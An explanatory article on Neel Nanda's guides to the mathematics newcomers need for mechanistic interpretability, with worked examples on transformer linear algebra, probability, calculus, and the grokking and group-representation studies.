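# Neel Nanda's advice on how much mathematics to learn before starting mechanistic interpretability

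## Mechanistic interpretability and the guides Nanda wrote for newcomers, 2022–2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network works, using its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). Between October 2022 and January 2023, Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher and now head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published three guides for newcomers to the field. Their advice on mathematics is to learn some linear algebra and the basics of probability and calculus, pick up the related programming and machine learning, and then start. Nanda and Jess Smith, his co-author on the first guide, thought that most newcomers badly overestimate what they need.

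### What the field tries to do

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so the finished network may translate French or add numbers without anyone knowing what algorithm it uses. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (2023), Nanda compares the researcher's job to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. The weights correspond to the binary, and the algorithm corresponds to the source code. Many other ways of explaining a network reveal less about its internal workings. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an input that most affected the output but doesn't show what the network did with them.

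*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets an ambitious goal of completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. It is an empirical bet that networks contain anything so orderly. Nanda called it a "bold hypothesis" in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023). He reasoned that a network learns some algorithm, and that the algorithms its architecture expresses most naturally tend to make sense to humans. He added that researchers can very easily trick themselves about what they have found.

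Two of the leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The guides of 2022 and 2023 predate both changes and prepare readers for the older reverse-engineering work.

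### Inside a transformer

Most of that work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It begins by looking up a vector for each token and adding another that marks the token's position. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers.

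The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its value at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLP layers are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

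Nanda explained to The Inside View that an attention head computes three vectors at each position. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful there, the key encodes what kind of information the position has, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then moves mostly the values whose keys best match the query to the current position.

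Nanda's example in the interview shows how two heads can combine into a small algorithm. Suppose "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Neel". A head in an early layer has recorded at each position which token came just before it, so the position of the earlier "Nanda" stores the fact that "Neel" came before it. A head in a later layer builds its keys from that record and its query from the current token. The best match is the earlier "Nanda", so the head copies that token forward by raising its logit. Researchers call the later head an induction head. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic first found induction heads in a toy model with two layers and no MLPs, and by 2023 he had seen them in basically every model he had looked at, up to 70 billion parameters.

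A beginner has to know the residual stream, attention layers, MLPs and logits well. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a tutorial from the winter 2022 cohort of MATS (a mentoring programme for AI safety research), lists these same parts as prerequisites.

### Nanda's own training

Nanda had studied a lot of mathematics before he entered the field. According to his *About Me*, he took a pure mathematics degree at Cambridge, graduating in 2020, and wrote notes for other students on functional analysis, measure theory and algebraic number theory. He also recorded ten hours of revision lectures on linear algebra and other undergraduate courses. After a year of AI safety internships, he joined Anthropic, where he worked on language models under Chris Olah, whom he credits with leading the young field. In the acknowledgements of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*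 (2023), which he wrote with Smith and three others, Nanda says the investigation would never have happened without mentorship from Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Olah.

Nanda had left Anthropic by the time he wrote the guides. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him that February as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field. Later that year he estimated that 30 to 50 people were working in mechanistic interpretability. The 2024 review still found the most accessible introductions scattered across blog posts and lists, including his.

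Nanda's own career is therefore weak evidence that a little mathematics is enough, because he never had to work in the field with only a little. He has taught and mentored many people who knew less mathematics than he did, which is a better basis for the advice, but he does not report in any of the three guides how they fared.

### The three guides

Nanda and Smith (2022) wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* for people who feel intimidated by AI research and imagine a huge gulf between where they are and where they need to be. They particularly had career-changers in mind, because they have limited time and energy. The guide lists skills, with a few recommended resources under each. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of posts on Nanda's site, dates the guide 24 October 2022.

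The second guide followed two months later. Nanda (2022), in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed people who were fairly new to the field but already knew they wanted to learn it; both his site and the forum LessWrong date the post 25 December 2022. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk, he described its readers as people thinking "This seems interesting, but what do I do?" The post is a course of study in four steps, most of them with a test for when to move on:

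- For general machine learning, the reader trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits.
- For transformers, the reader writes GPT-2.
- For tools, the reader works through a tutorial for TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for inspecting models, and checks that 80% of the solutions make sense.
- An optional last step is a quick tour of the field's concepts.

Nanda then suggested ways to start a first project, such as replicating a paper or picking a problem from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the series of posts that begins with this guide. He wanted learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models.

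*Concrete Steps* has no list of mathematics, but links to the *Barebones Guide* for any prerequisites readers lack. Nanda now recommends *Concrete Steps* as the better starting point in a note at the top of the *Barebones Guide*, so readers who follow his advice have to click a link to find the mathematics.

When a commenter asked how long the four steps take, Nanda guessed 10 to 40 hours for the machine-learning prerequisites, 10 to 20 each for writing the transformer and learning the tools, and 5 to 20 for the tour. These add up to 35 to 100 hours. He said he was extremely uncertain and had kept the figures out of the post so that slower readers would not feel bad. His estimate for the prerequisites presumably was for people who already knew most of the mathematics, since 40 hours would be tight for someone learning linear algebra, probability and calculus for the first time.

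The third guide is the quickstart, a compressed version of *Concrete Steps* for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The hackathon ran from 20 to 23 January 2023, according to its page (Alignment Jam, 2023), though Nanda's site dates its copy of the guide 31 January. Participants worked in groups of two to six for 48 hours and submitted 15 projects, one of which reported a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that encodes the word "an". The page does not record how much mathematics the participants knew, so the projects show only that people can produce something in a weekend.

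Nanda asks least of the reader in the quickstart. One suggested project, looking for patterns in the texts that most activate a given neuron, requires no real understanding of transformers. Here he only recommends writing GPT-2 as an exercise, and readers don't have to finish it. He lowered the requirements because participants had only a weekend, which he told them was too short to deal with the prerequisites properly. He also told them that the bar for entry, though lower than in other areas of AI alignment, "is still far from zero".

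### What the claim is

In the *Barebones Guide*, Nanda and Smith write that "people wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". They list the skills they consider essential to understand mechanistic interpretability, write code for it and "ideally contribute useful research".

| Area | What the guide asks for | How to tell when it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Deep, intuitive understanding of a few ideas about bases and matrices; three further topics as a bonus | No test |
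| Probability | Basics | No test |
| Calculus | Gradients, the chain rule and the idea behind backpropagation, the method that computes how to adjust the weights in training | No test |
| Python and NumPy (a library for numerical arrays) | Basics | Roughly the first third of a set of 100 NumPy exercises |
| Machine learning in general | A rough grounding | No test; one introductory video covers the essentials |
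| PyTorch (a library for building neural networks) | Basics | A linear regression that runs on a graphics processor |
| Transformers | Deep understanding of all the moving parts | A working GPT-2 |

A summary that mentions only linear algebra and probability leaves out calculus and programming, and programming takes up more of the guide than mathematics does. Such a summary also makes the advice sound easier to follow than it is, because someone who knows the mathematics but cannot write PyTorch is not ready by the guide's list.

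As the right-hand column shows, most of the practical items come with an exercise that learners can use to judge when to stop, but the mathematical items do not. For linear algebra, the guide recommends either the videos of 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel known for its animations, or *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a proof-based university textbook. A learner could watch the videos in a few days or spend a term on the book, and either would follow the advice. The guide is therefore fairly precise about which topics to learn, but not about how many hours to spend on them.

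Nanda and Smith say that the list is enough to begin. Many more skills are nice to have, they write, but a person with the listed ones should "just jump in" and pick up the others by working on research ideas directly. They do not say that the list is enough for every paper in the field, or that no research needs more mathematics. *Concrete Steps* is similarly modest, promising a "decent level of baseline knowledge" and warning that important original research is very hard, especially as a first project without a mentor. Still, Nanda and Smith write of contributing useful research, which takes more than being able to follow a tutorial. They think that a person who knows only what is on the list can do some worthwhile work, and this claim can be checked against the papers the field produces.

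Nanda and Smith do not recommend the same brevity for studying the transformer. They say that practitioners can treat the model as a black box in much of ordinary machine learning, but that mechanistic interpretability requires deep knowledge of the architecture and how its parts fit together. Still, beginners can more or less ignore every variety of transformer except the GPT-2 kind, in which each token can draw only on tokens before it.

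Their test for this knowledge has changed. The copy of the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum keeps an earlier wording, in which Nanda and Smith set the "good (but hard)" exercise of coding and training a tiny GPT-2. After a LessWrong reader reported dead links, Nanda pointed to a new tutorial. The learner now fills in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, and automatic tests check each piece of code. In the quickstart, Nanda estimated that the notebook would take two to eight hours. In both versions, Nanda and Smith tell readers who succeed that they "basically fully understand the transformer architecture", and the mathematics list is identical.

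The GPT-2 exercise is also the closest the guides come to testing linear algebra, because most of the code consists of matrix multiplications. It tests the subject only partially, since a careful programmer can pass by putting every multiplication in the right order, without considering what a change of basis would do to the residual stream.

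## The mathematics on the 2022 list and what each part is for

Nanda and Smith ask for more depth in linear algebra than in probability or calculus. This suits transformers, whose computation is mostly adding vectors and multiplying them by matrices. Four of the linear algebra topics are core, and the other three are a bonus.

### Bases, and why coordinates can mislead

Three of the four core ideas concern bases. A vector space is a collection of vectors that one can add together and multiply by numbers. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to make each vector in the space, and the amounts of each direction are the vector's coordinates. A change of basis replaces the directions, and therefore the coordinates, but leaves the vector unchanged, much as an arrow on a table stays put when someone turns the graph paper under it.

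Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of GPT-2 Small's 768, its value at some position were (3, 1), and a neuron in the next MLP layer had input weights (1, 1). The neuron's input is the dot product of the two vectors. We multiply matching coordinates and add the products to get 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Rotating the axes by 45° changes every coordinate of both vectors but leaves the dot product at 4.

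| | Original axes | Axes rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) |
| Neuron's weights | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Dot product | 4 | 4 |

The neuron appears to use both coordinates equally on the original axes and only the first coordinate on the rotated ones. Both descriptions are equally correct, because the neuron receives 4 either way.

A vector space has no canonical basis when nothing in the space itself singles out one set of axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically. They therefore say the stream has no "privileged basis". A beginner who prints out the 300th coordinate and asks what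 concept it stands for is probably asking a bad question. Nelson Elhage made the same point to programmers in *Transformers for Software Engineers*, a tutorial the guide recommends from the blog Made of Bugs. His code treats the residual stream as an opaque object that layers can query and update without direct access to its individual numbers.

Researchers look for meaningful directions. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda explains that a model might store a property such as "this text is Python code" as a direction because a later layer can recover it with a dot product, an operation the layer performs anyway.

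MLP neurons are different because each one applies a nonlinear function to its input before passing on the result. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to each coordinate of (3, 1) changes nothing. On the rotated axes, the same vector is (2.83, −1.41), and ReLU turns it into (2.83, 0), which is (2, 2) on the original axes. The choice of axes affects the result, so the neurons' own axes are privileged.

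People can't necessarily interpret a privileged basis, and Nanda's glossary describes the idea that each neuron stands for one feature as "at best only slightly true for transformers". Later evidence is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neuron activations as when they used coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Someone who had learnt only that "coordinates mean nothing" would have missed this line of work.

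Even in the residual stream, some coordinates can stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Yet when the researchers rotated a trained model, its loss barely changed, so the finished network did not depend on the axes. They suspect the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored axes as special. A single coordinate need not mean anything, and a striking one may be a by-product of training.

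### Matrices as linear maps

The fourth core idea is that a matrix is a linear map between two vector spaces, or from a space to itself. A map is linear if applying it to a sum gives the sum of the separate results, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. For example, the final matrix in GPT-2 Small maps a 768-dimensional space to a space with about 50,000 dimensions, one for each token's logit.

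Linearity lets a researcher divide up the credit for a prediction. The final vector is a sum of outputs from heads and MLP layers, so the researcher can apply the last matrix to each output separately. If one head adds 1.5 to a token's logit, another adds 0.8 and an MLP layer subtracts 0.3, and these are the only contributions, the logit is 2. The sum is exact only if the researcher holds the final rescaling step fixed, since that step is not linear.

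Multiplying two matrices gives a single matrix that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. In an attention head, one matrix turns the residual stream at the source position into a value vector, and a second turns that vector into the head's output. Elhage and colleagues multiply the two into a single value-output matrix. They note that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient", but combining the matrices removes an intermediate vector whose coordinates had no meaning of their own.

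In GPT-2 Small the combined matrix is 768 × 768, but the value vector in the middle has only 64 dimensions. The matrix therefore has rank at most 64, where rank is the number of dimensions its outputs can fill. This means a head cannot copy the whole residual stream from one position to another. Everything it writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and at least 704 independent directions at the source have no effect on what it moves. Together, the 12 heads in each layer could in principle cover all 768 dimensions.

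### The bonus topics in linear algebra

Rank limits how many directions a head can use, and singular value decomposition (SVD), the first of the bonus topics, finds out which ones they are. It writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. For the GPT-2 head this amounts to a sum of at most 64 simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

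Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming vector with an input direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ (the singular value), and writes the result along an output direction u. Textbooks call u the left singular vector and v the right one. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) can confuse a beginner comparing papers because its left vectors are the directions a head reads from, as happens when vectors are rows instead of columns.

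A head may do several jobs, which is one reason to take it apart. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports a case in GPT-2 where one of a head's 64 pieces connects to a particular head in the next layer with a strength five standard deviations above the average for all 64. The connection is far weaker when one compares the whole matrices. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise finds separate directions with separate functions inside a single head. To interpret a direction, a researcher can multiply it by the model's output matrix and list the tokens that score highest. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies this technique to heads involved in recalling facts.

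These directions are not guaranteed to match concepts, because SVD always returns perpendicular directions and a model may store its concepts along directions that aren't. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers theoretical and empirical support for a match, but only under some conditions. Nanda and Smith could reasonably call SVD a bonus for someone starting out, though it is closer to a requirement for reading recent work on the insides of attention heads.

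The second bonus topic is orthogonal matrices, and why changing to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis. The directions in an orthonormal basis have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix whose columns form such a basis, and multiplying by it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The 45° rotation was one example. If the first basis direction were doubled in length instead, (3, 1) would become (1.5, 1) and (1, 1) would become (0.5, 1), so their dot product in the new coordinates would be 1.75 instead of 4.

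When a reader asked what the guide meant here, a reply under Nanda and Smith's post, evidently by Nanda, explained that many operations in a transformer depend on lengths and right angles. In particular, a layer reads a feature by projecting the stream onto one direction and ignoring everything perpendicular to it. Nanda's glossary, however, says that dot products stay the same under any change of basis. Both statements can be true, because the glossary's holds if the weights are adjusted to match the new basis. If the stream's first coordinate halves, the neuron's first weight can double, and 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 is still 4. Comparisons between two activation vectors, such as the angle between them, are guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations and reflections. Learners will meet such comparisons constantly, so this is perhaps the bonus topic that most deserves to be moved to the core.

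The last bonus topic is eigenvalues and eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find attention heads that copy. They combined a head's value-output matrix with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The resulting matrix shows how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, as copying would. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model were copying significantly.

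"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, with two tokens, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (−3, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2. But its bottom-right entry is −1, so attending to the second token makes that token less likely to come next. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues indicate copying on average, and an individual token can still do the opposite.

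### Probability

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as a neuron's activation on a randomly chosen prompt. Its distribution describes how likely each value is. Its expected value is the average under that distribution, and its standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from that average. Researchers use expected values in mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset to see how much the output depends on that component. Arora and colleagues tested their sets of neurons by replacing everything outside each set with its average and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb.

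Log likelihood connects the model's outputs to its training. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With only two possible tokens, whose logits are 2 and 0, the first has probability

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

If the first token is correct, the log likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.88, or −0.13, and the loss is its negative, 0.13. If the second token were correct, the loss would be 2.13. The two losses differ by exactly 2, as do the two logits. Adding 5 to both logits would leave every probability unchanged, so a single logit is hard to interpret, and researchers often measure the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer instead.

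The list also includes "maximum value estimators", which is not a standard term. Nanda and Smith probably meant maximum likelihood estimators, which are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. A reader who posted definitions under their guide, most of them written by ChatGPT, took the phrase to include a variant that also accounts for prior beliefs. Maximum likelihood matters most for language models, because training a model to minimise its average loss is the same as searching for the weights that make the training text most likely.

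The simplest transformer has no layers and has to predict the next token from the current one alone. If "Obama" follows "Barack" in 90 of the 100 places where "Barack" appears in the training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.9 after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues use this case to explain the direct path from input token to output logits, which exists in every transformer and tends to hold statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens.

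Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used the normal distribution, or bell curve, to test for a privileged basis in the residual stream. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. The measured coordinates had far too many extreme values, but they fit a normal distribution after the researchers applied a random rotation, as predicted.

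By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent samples is approximately normal, whatever distribution they come from, provided its standard deviation is finite. This helps researchers judge whether an experiment used enough prompts. If the effect of removing a head varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2. By the theorem, that average should fall within about 0.4 of the true one 95% of the time. A newcomer could probably postpone this theorem with less harm than anything else on the list, as long as they remember that ten prompts is a small sample.

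### Calculus

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the two-token prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so a small increase in that logit lowers the loss by about 0.12 times the increase.

The chain rule gives the slope across several steps by multiplying the slopes of the individual steps. Suppose a neuron affects only the correct token's logit, through a weight of 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is −0.12. The slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation is 0.5 × −0.12 = −0.06. Backpropagation repeats this calculation backwards through the whole network, adding up the contributions wherever a number affects the loss by more than one route. Nanda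 and Smith want learners to see that backpropagation is "just the chain rule on multivariate functions". PyTorch does the arithmetic, so learners don't have to differentiate a transformer by hand.

Training uses these slopes to adjust weights, but an interpretability researcher can use them to estimate what would happen if an activation were different:

estimated effect = change in activation × gradient

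Switching the neuron off changes its activation by −2, so the estimated effect on the loss is −2 × −0.06, an increase of 0.12. The true increase is 0.19, because the slope steepens as the logit falls from 2 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.73, while the estimate uses only the starting slope. The estimate is faster because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons at once, whereas measuring their effects directly takes a separate run of the model for each neuron.

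A more careful method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the old activation and the new one. In the example, even a single slope taken halfway gives 0.18. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for this method and compared it with one that treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs only one pass. The single-pass method did better in almost all settings, and about 200 of the neurons it picked out almost completely accounted for the model's choice of verb. The researchers confirmed this with ablations on the original model, which was sensible because gradient estimates can be far off.

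### Choosing between the recommended resources

Nanda and Smith do not suggest who should choose the 3Blue1Brown videos over the much slower *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The videos cover bases, linear maps and eigenvectors but leave out SVD, which the textbook includes.

None of the four core ideas requires a proof, and the stated goal is intuition, so the videos fit the guide better than the textbook does. A career-changer who treated the textbook as the entry requirement would spend most of their preparation on proofs that the rest of the list never requires. But watching the videos involves no practice, and a viewer can finish the series feeling fluent without being able to change the basis of a two-dimensional vector. A few calculations on paper or in NumPy would quickly expose that gap. The guide names no course or book for probability or calculus, although Andrej Karpathy's introductory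 video, which it recommends under machine learning, builds backpropagation from scratch.

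## The warning against long preparation, tested on Nanda's own papers, 2022–2023

Nanda and Smith wrote for people with little time. The textbook would be harmless for someone with unlimited time, but newcomers who overestimate what they need lose hours they could have spent on research. Ten hours a week on proofs for a 12-week term comes to 120 hours, which is more than Nanda's highest guess for how long all four steps of his December 2022 guide would take.

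### The case for starting early

In the December guide, Nanda adds a reason specific to this field. Someone who knows the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes, where ordinary machine learning might take hours or days. A free online notebook is enough for models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium. A learner who suspects that an attention head copies names can switch it off and see the same afternoon whether the model still gets the name right. Because guesses can be tested so quickly, Nanda sees no sharp boundary between reading a paper and doing research, and he wants readers to test a paper's basic claims on the model as they read.

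A project also shows learners which of their gaps matter. Before starting, they can only guess whether they will need eigenvalues or the central limit theorem, but by halfway through they have found out by getting stuck. It follows, as Nanda advises, that learners in doubt should move on to interpretability and go back when they notice something is missing.

Nanda made the exercise with handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) the stopping point for general machine learning so that learners would aim for enough intuition and context to learn more, rather than for deep knowledge. The exercise requires little mathematics, since PyTorch computes the gradients and a learner can complete it without changing a basis.

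The other rules limit how long people dither after starting. At least a third of their time should go to code and experiments, so someone with 30 hours would spend at least ten on them. Anyone who feels stuck after several weeks on one approach, such as reading around the field, should try another for a few days. People who can't choose a problem might try five for a day or two each and keep their favourite.

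Nanda and Smith warn people about misjudging how much mathematics they need, but they recommend the bonus topics as useful. Nanda also warns about the opposite error, telling beginners that research is always harder than they think. He does not call studying mathematics a trap in the 2022–2023 guides. On The Inside View, he more sharply criticised a different habit, in which people "form beautiful, elegant hypotheses" from toy models and never check them on real language models.

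Nanda's argument against long preparation is strongest for practical skills. Code that multiplies the wrong matrices usually crashes or fails a test, so the learner finds out quickly. But a gap in mathematics may produce no error, and then the advice to go back and fill gaps when you notice them is not much help. Two of Nanda's own papers from this period use mathematics that is not on his list, and how he and his co-authors found it is a good test of that advice.

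### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* explains how a one-layer transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour on a 12-hour dial is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position on the dial as 60°, or 2 o'clock, because a full turn is 360°.

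The network had to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 gave 37. Nanda and his colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking", and Nanda hoped to explain it by working out what the network had learned.

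The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. This is less impressive than it sounds, as Nanda pointed out to The Inside View, because the embedding is a lookup table and only has to store the right values for 113 inputs. Combining two numbers is harder, since the network has their cosines and sines and needs those of the total angle. Two identities from school trigonometry supply them:

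cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the clock, 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, while 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The transformer's attention and MLP layers do this multiplication.

To score each possible answer, the network in effect subtracts that answer's angle and takes the cosine of the angle that is left. The right answer leaves no angle and scores 1. But with 113 numbers on the dial, the closest wrong answer scores almost as high, at 0.998.

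The network solves this by using several circles with different frequencies. In the main model the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, counting from 0 to 113 takes 14 laps of the circle. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

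In a 2024 talk, Nanda described how he first made progress. When he reduced the embedding to a few dimensions, he saw circles, which had also appeared in plots from earlier work. A heat map of one neuron's activation across all pairs of inputs showed a regular repeating pattern. He thought this looked periodic and that he should apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. Of the 56 possible frequencies for 113 numbers, only six were strong in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of those.

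The researchers then tested this account. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. The matrix from neurons to logits had a rank of about 10, as expected if the network needs one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies.

Much of this work uses ideas a reader of the 2022 list would know. Rank and projection are linear algebra, and many career-changers will remember the trigonometry from school. The Fourier transform is a change to an orthonormal basis, or "just a rotation", as Nanda put it in the talk, so a reader who has understood the list's core ideas and its orthonormal bonus topic can follow what it does. But the list does not include this particular basis, or the advice to try it when something repeats.

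Nanda, a trained mathematician, told AXRP that he still had to stare at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, and then spent another week or two refining it. He said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". A DeepMind researcher had independently come up with the same algorithm, which Nanda took as evidence that people who engage with the problem can reasonably arrive at it. He may be right, but a DeepMind researcher's success is weak evidence that career-changers could do the same.

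### From clocks to groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the algorithm from clocks to all finite groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. The rotations of a clock hand by whole hours form a group. So do the 120 ways of reordering five objects, a group called S₅. In S₅, doing two reorderings in the opposite order often gives a different result.

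A matrix can describe a reordering of five objects, which a single angle can't. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. For the clock, these are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, and their entries are the cosines and sines from the previous algorithm. One representation of S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices, which describe rotations and reflections of the four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. This shape has five corners, and each reordering of them corresponds to exactly one rotation or reflection.

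The general algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined operation.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries of the result.

If c is right, the last multiplication undoes everything and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For a clock, the sum is twice the cosine of the leftover angle, which is double the earlier score. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the sum equals the number of objects left in their original places, minus 1. The right answer leaves all five in place and scores 4, while a candidate that is wrong by one swap scores 2.

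Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in a small network trained on S₅. One was the 4 × 4 representation, and the other uses a single number, 1 or −1, to record whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The embedding matrices could have had rank 120, but their rank was only 17, which is 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus 1 for the single number. Networks trained from other random starting points used other representations, so knowing the family of possible algorithms was not enough to predict which ones a given network would learn.

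Representation theory is much further from the 2022 list than Fourier analysis is. Few people meet it before the later years of a mathematics degree, and Nanda, who had such a degree, did not think of using it himself. He told The Inside View that he had no idea how networks handled S₅. He raised the puzzle at a party, where two people suggested representation theory was probably involved, and one of them later sent him a first draft of the algorithm.

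In the same interview, Nanda mentioned a "fairly compelling rebuttal" of the group paper, which he had not yet read. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises later findings that networks can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition when researchers change the training settings. For instance, one-layer MLPs used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. This partly supports Nanda's preference for experiments, since even someone who knew the theory perfectly would have had to look inside each network to find out what it was doing.

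### Would a beginner know what was missing?

Nanda competed for the UK in the International Mathematical Olympiad before taking his degree, so a sceptic could object that when he writes down what the work requires, he may leave out mathematics he no longer notices himself using. Someone with that background tries a Fourier transform almost by reflex when he sees a repeating pattern.

The omission matters because Nanda thought newcomers could work on modular addition. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the first account of the algorithm that August in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They ended with ideas for further work and recommended the problem to people who wanted to get into the field, since it is concrete and needs only tiny models. The list of prerequisites came out two months later without Fourier analysis or group theory. Nanda and Smith had both worked on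 modular addition, so they presumably left Fourier analysis out on purpose.

There was a reasonable case for leaving Fourier analysis and representation theory out of the guides. These were two particular projects, and plenty of others need neither subject. Studying induction heads, for example, requires an understanding of attention but no Fourier analysis. By February 2023 Nanda had told AXRP that his interests had mostly moved on from such small artificial tasks to language models. The guides are about how to start, and a list of the mathematics for every project a beginner might choose would have no natural end and would include both subjects, which most readers would never use.

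Learning a topic for a project also takes less time than taking a course in it. PyTorch can compute a Fourier transform with one function, so the learner mainly has to understand what the output means. Someone comfortable with changes of basis could probably learn this in a few days. Representation theory would take longer, but a reader can follow the algorithm with only a few definitions and the fact that the identity matrix has the largest diagonal sum.

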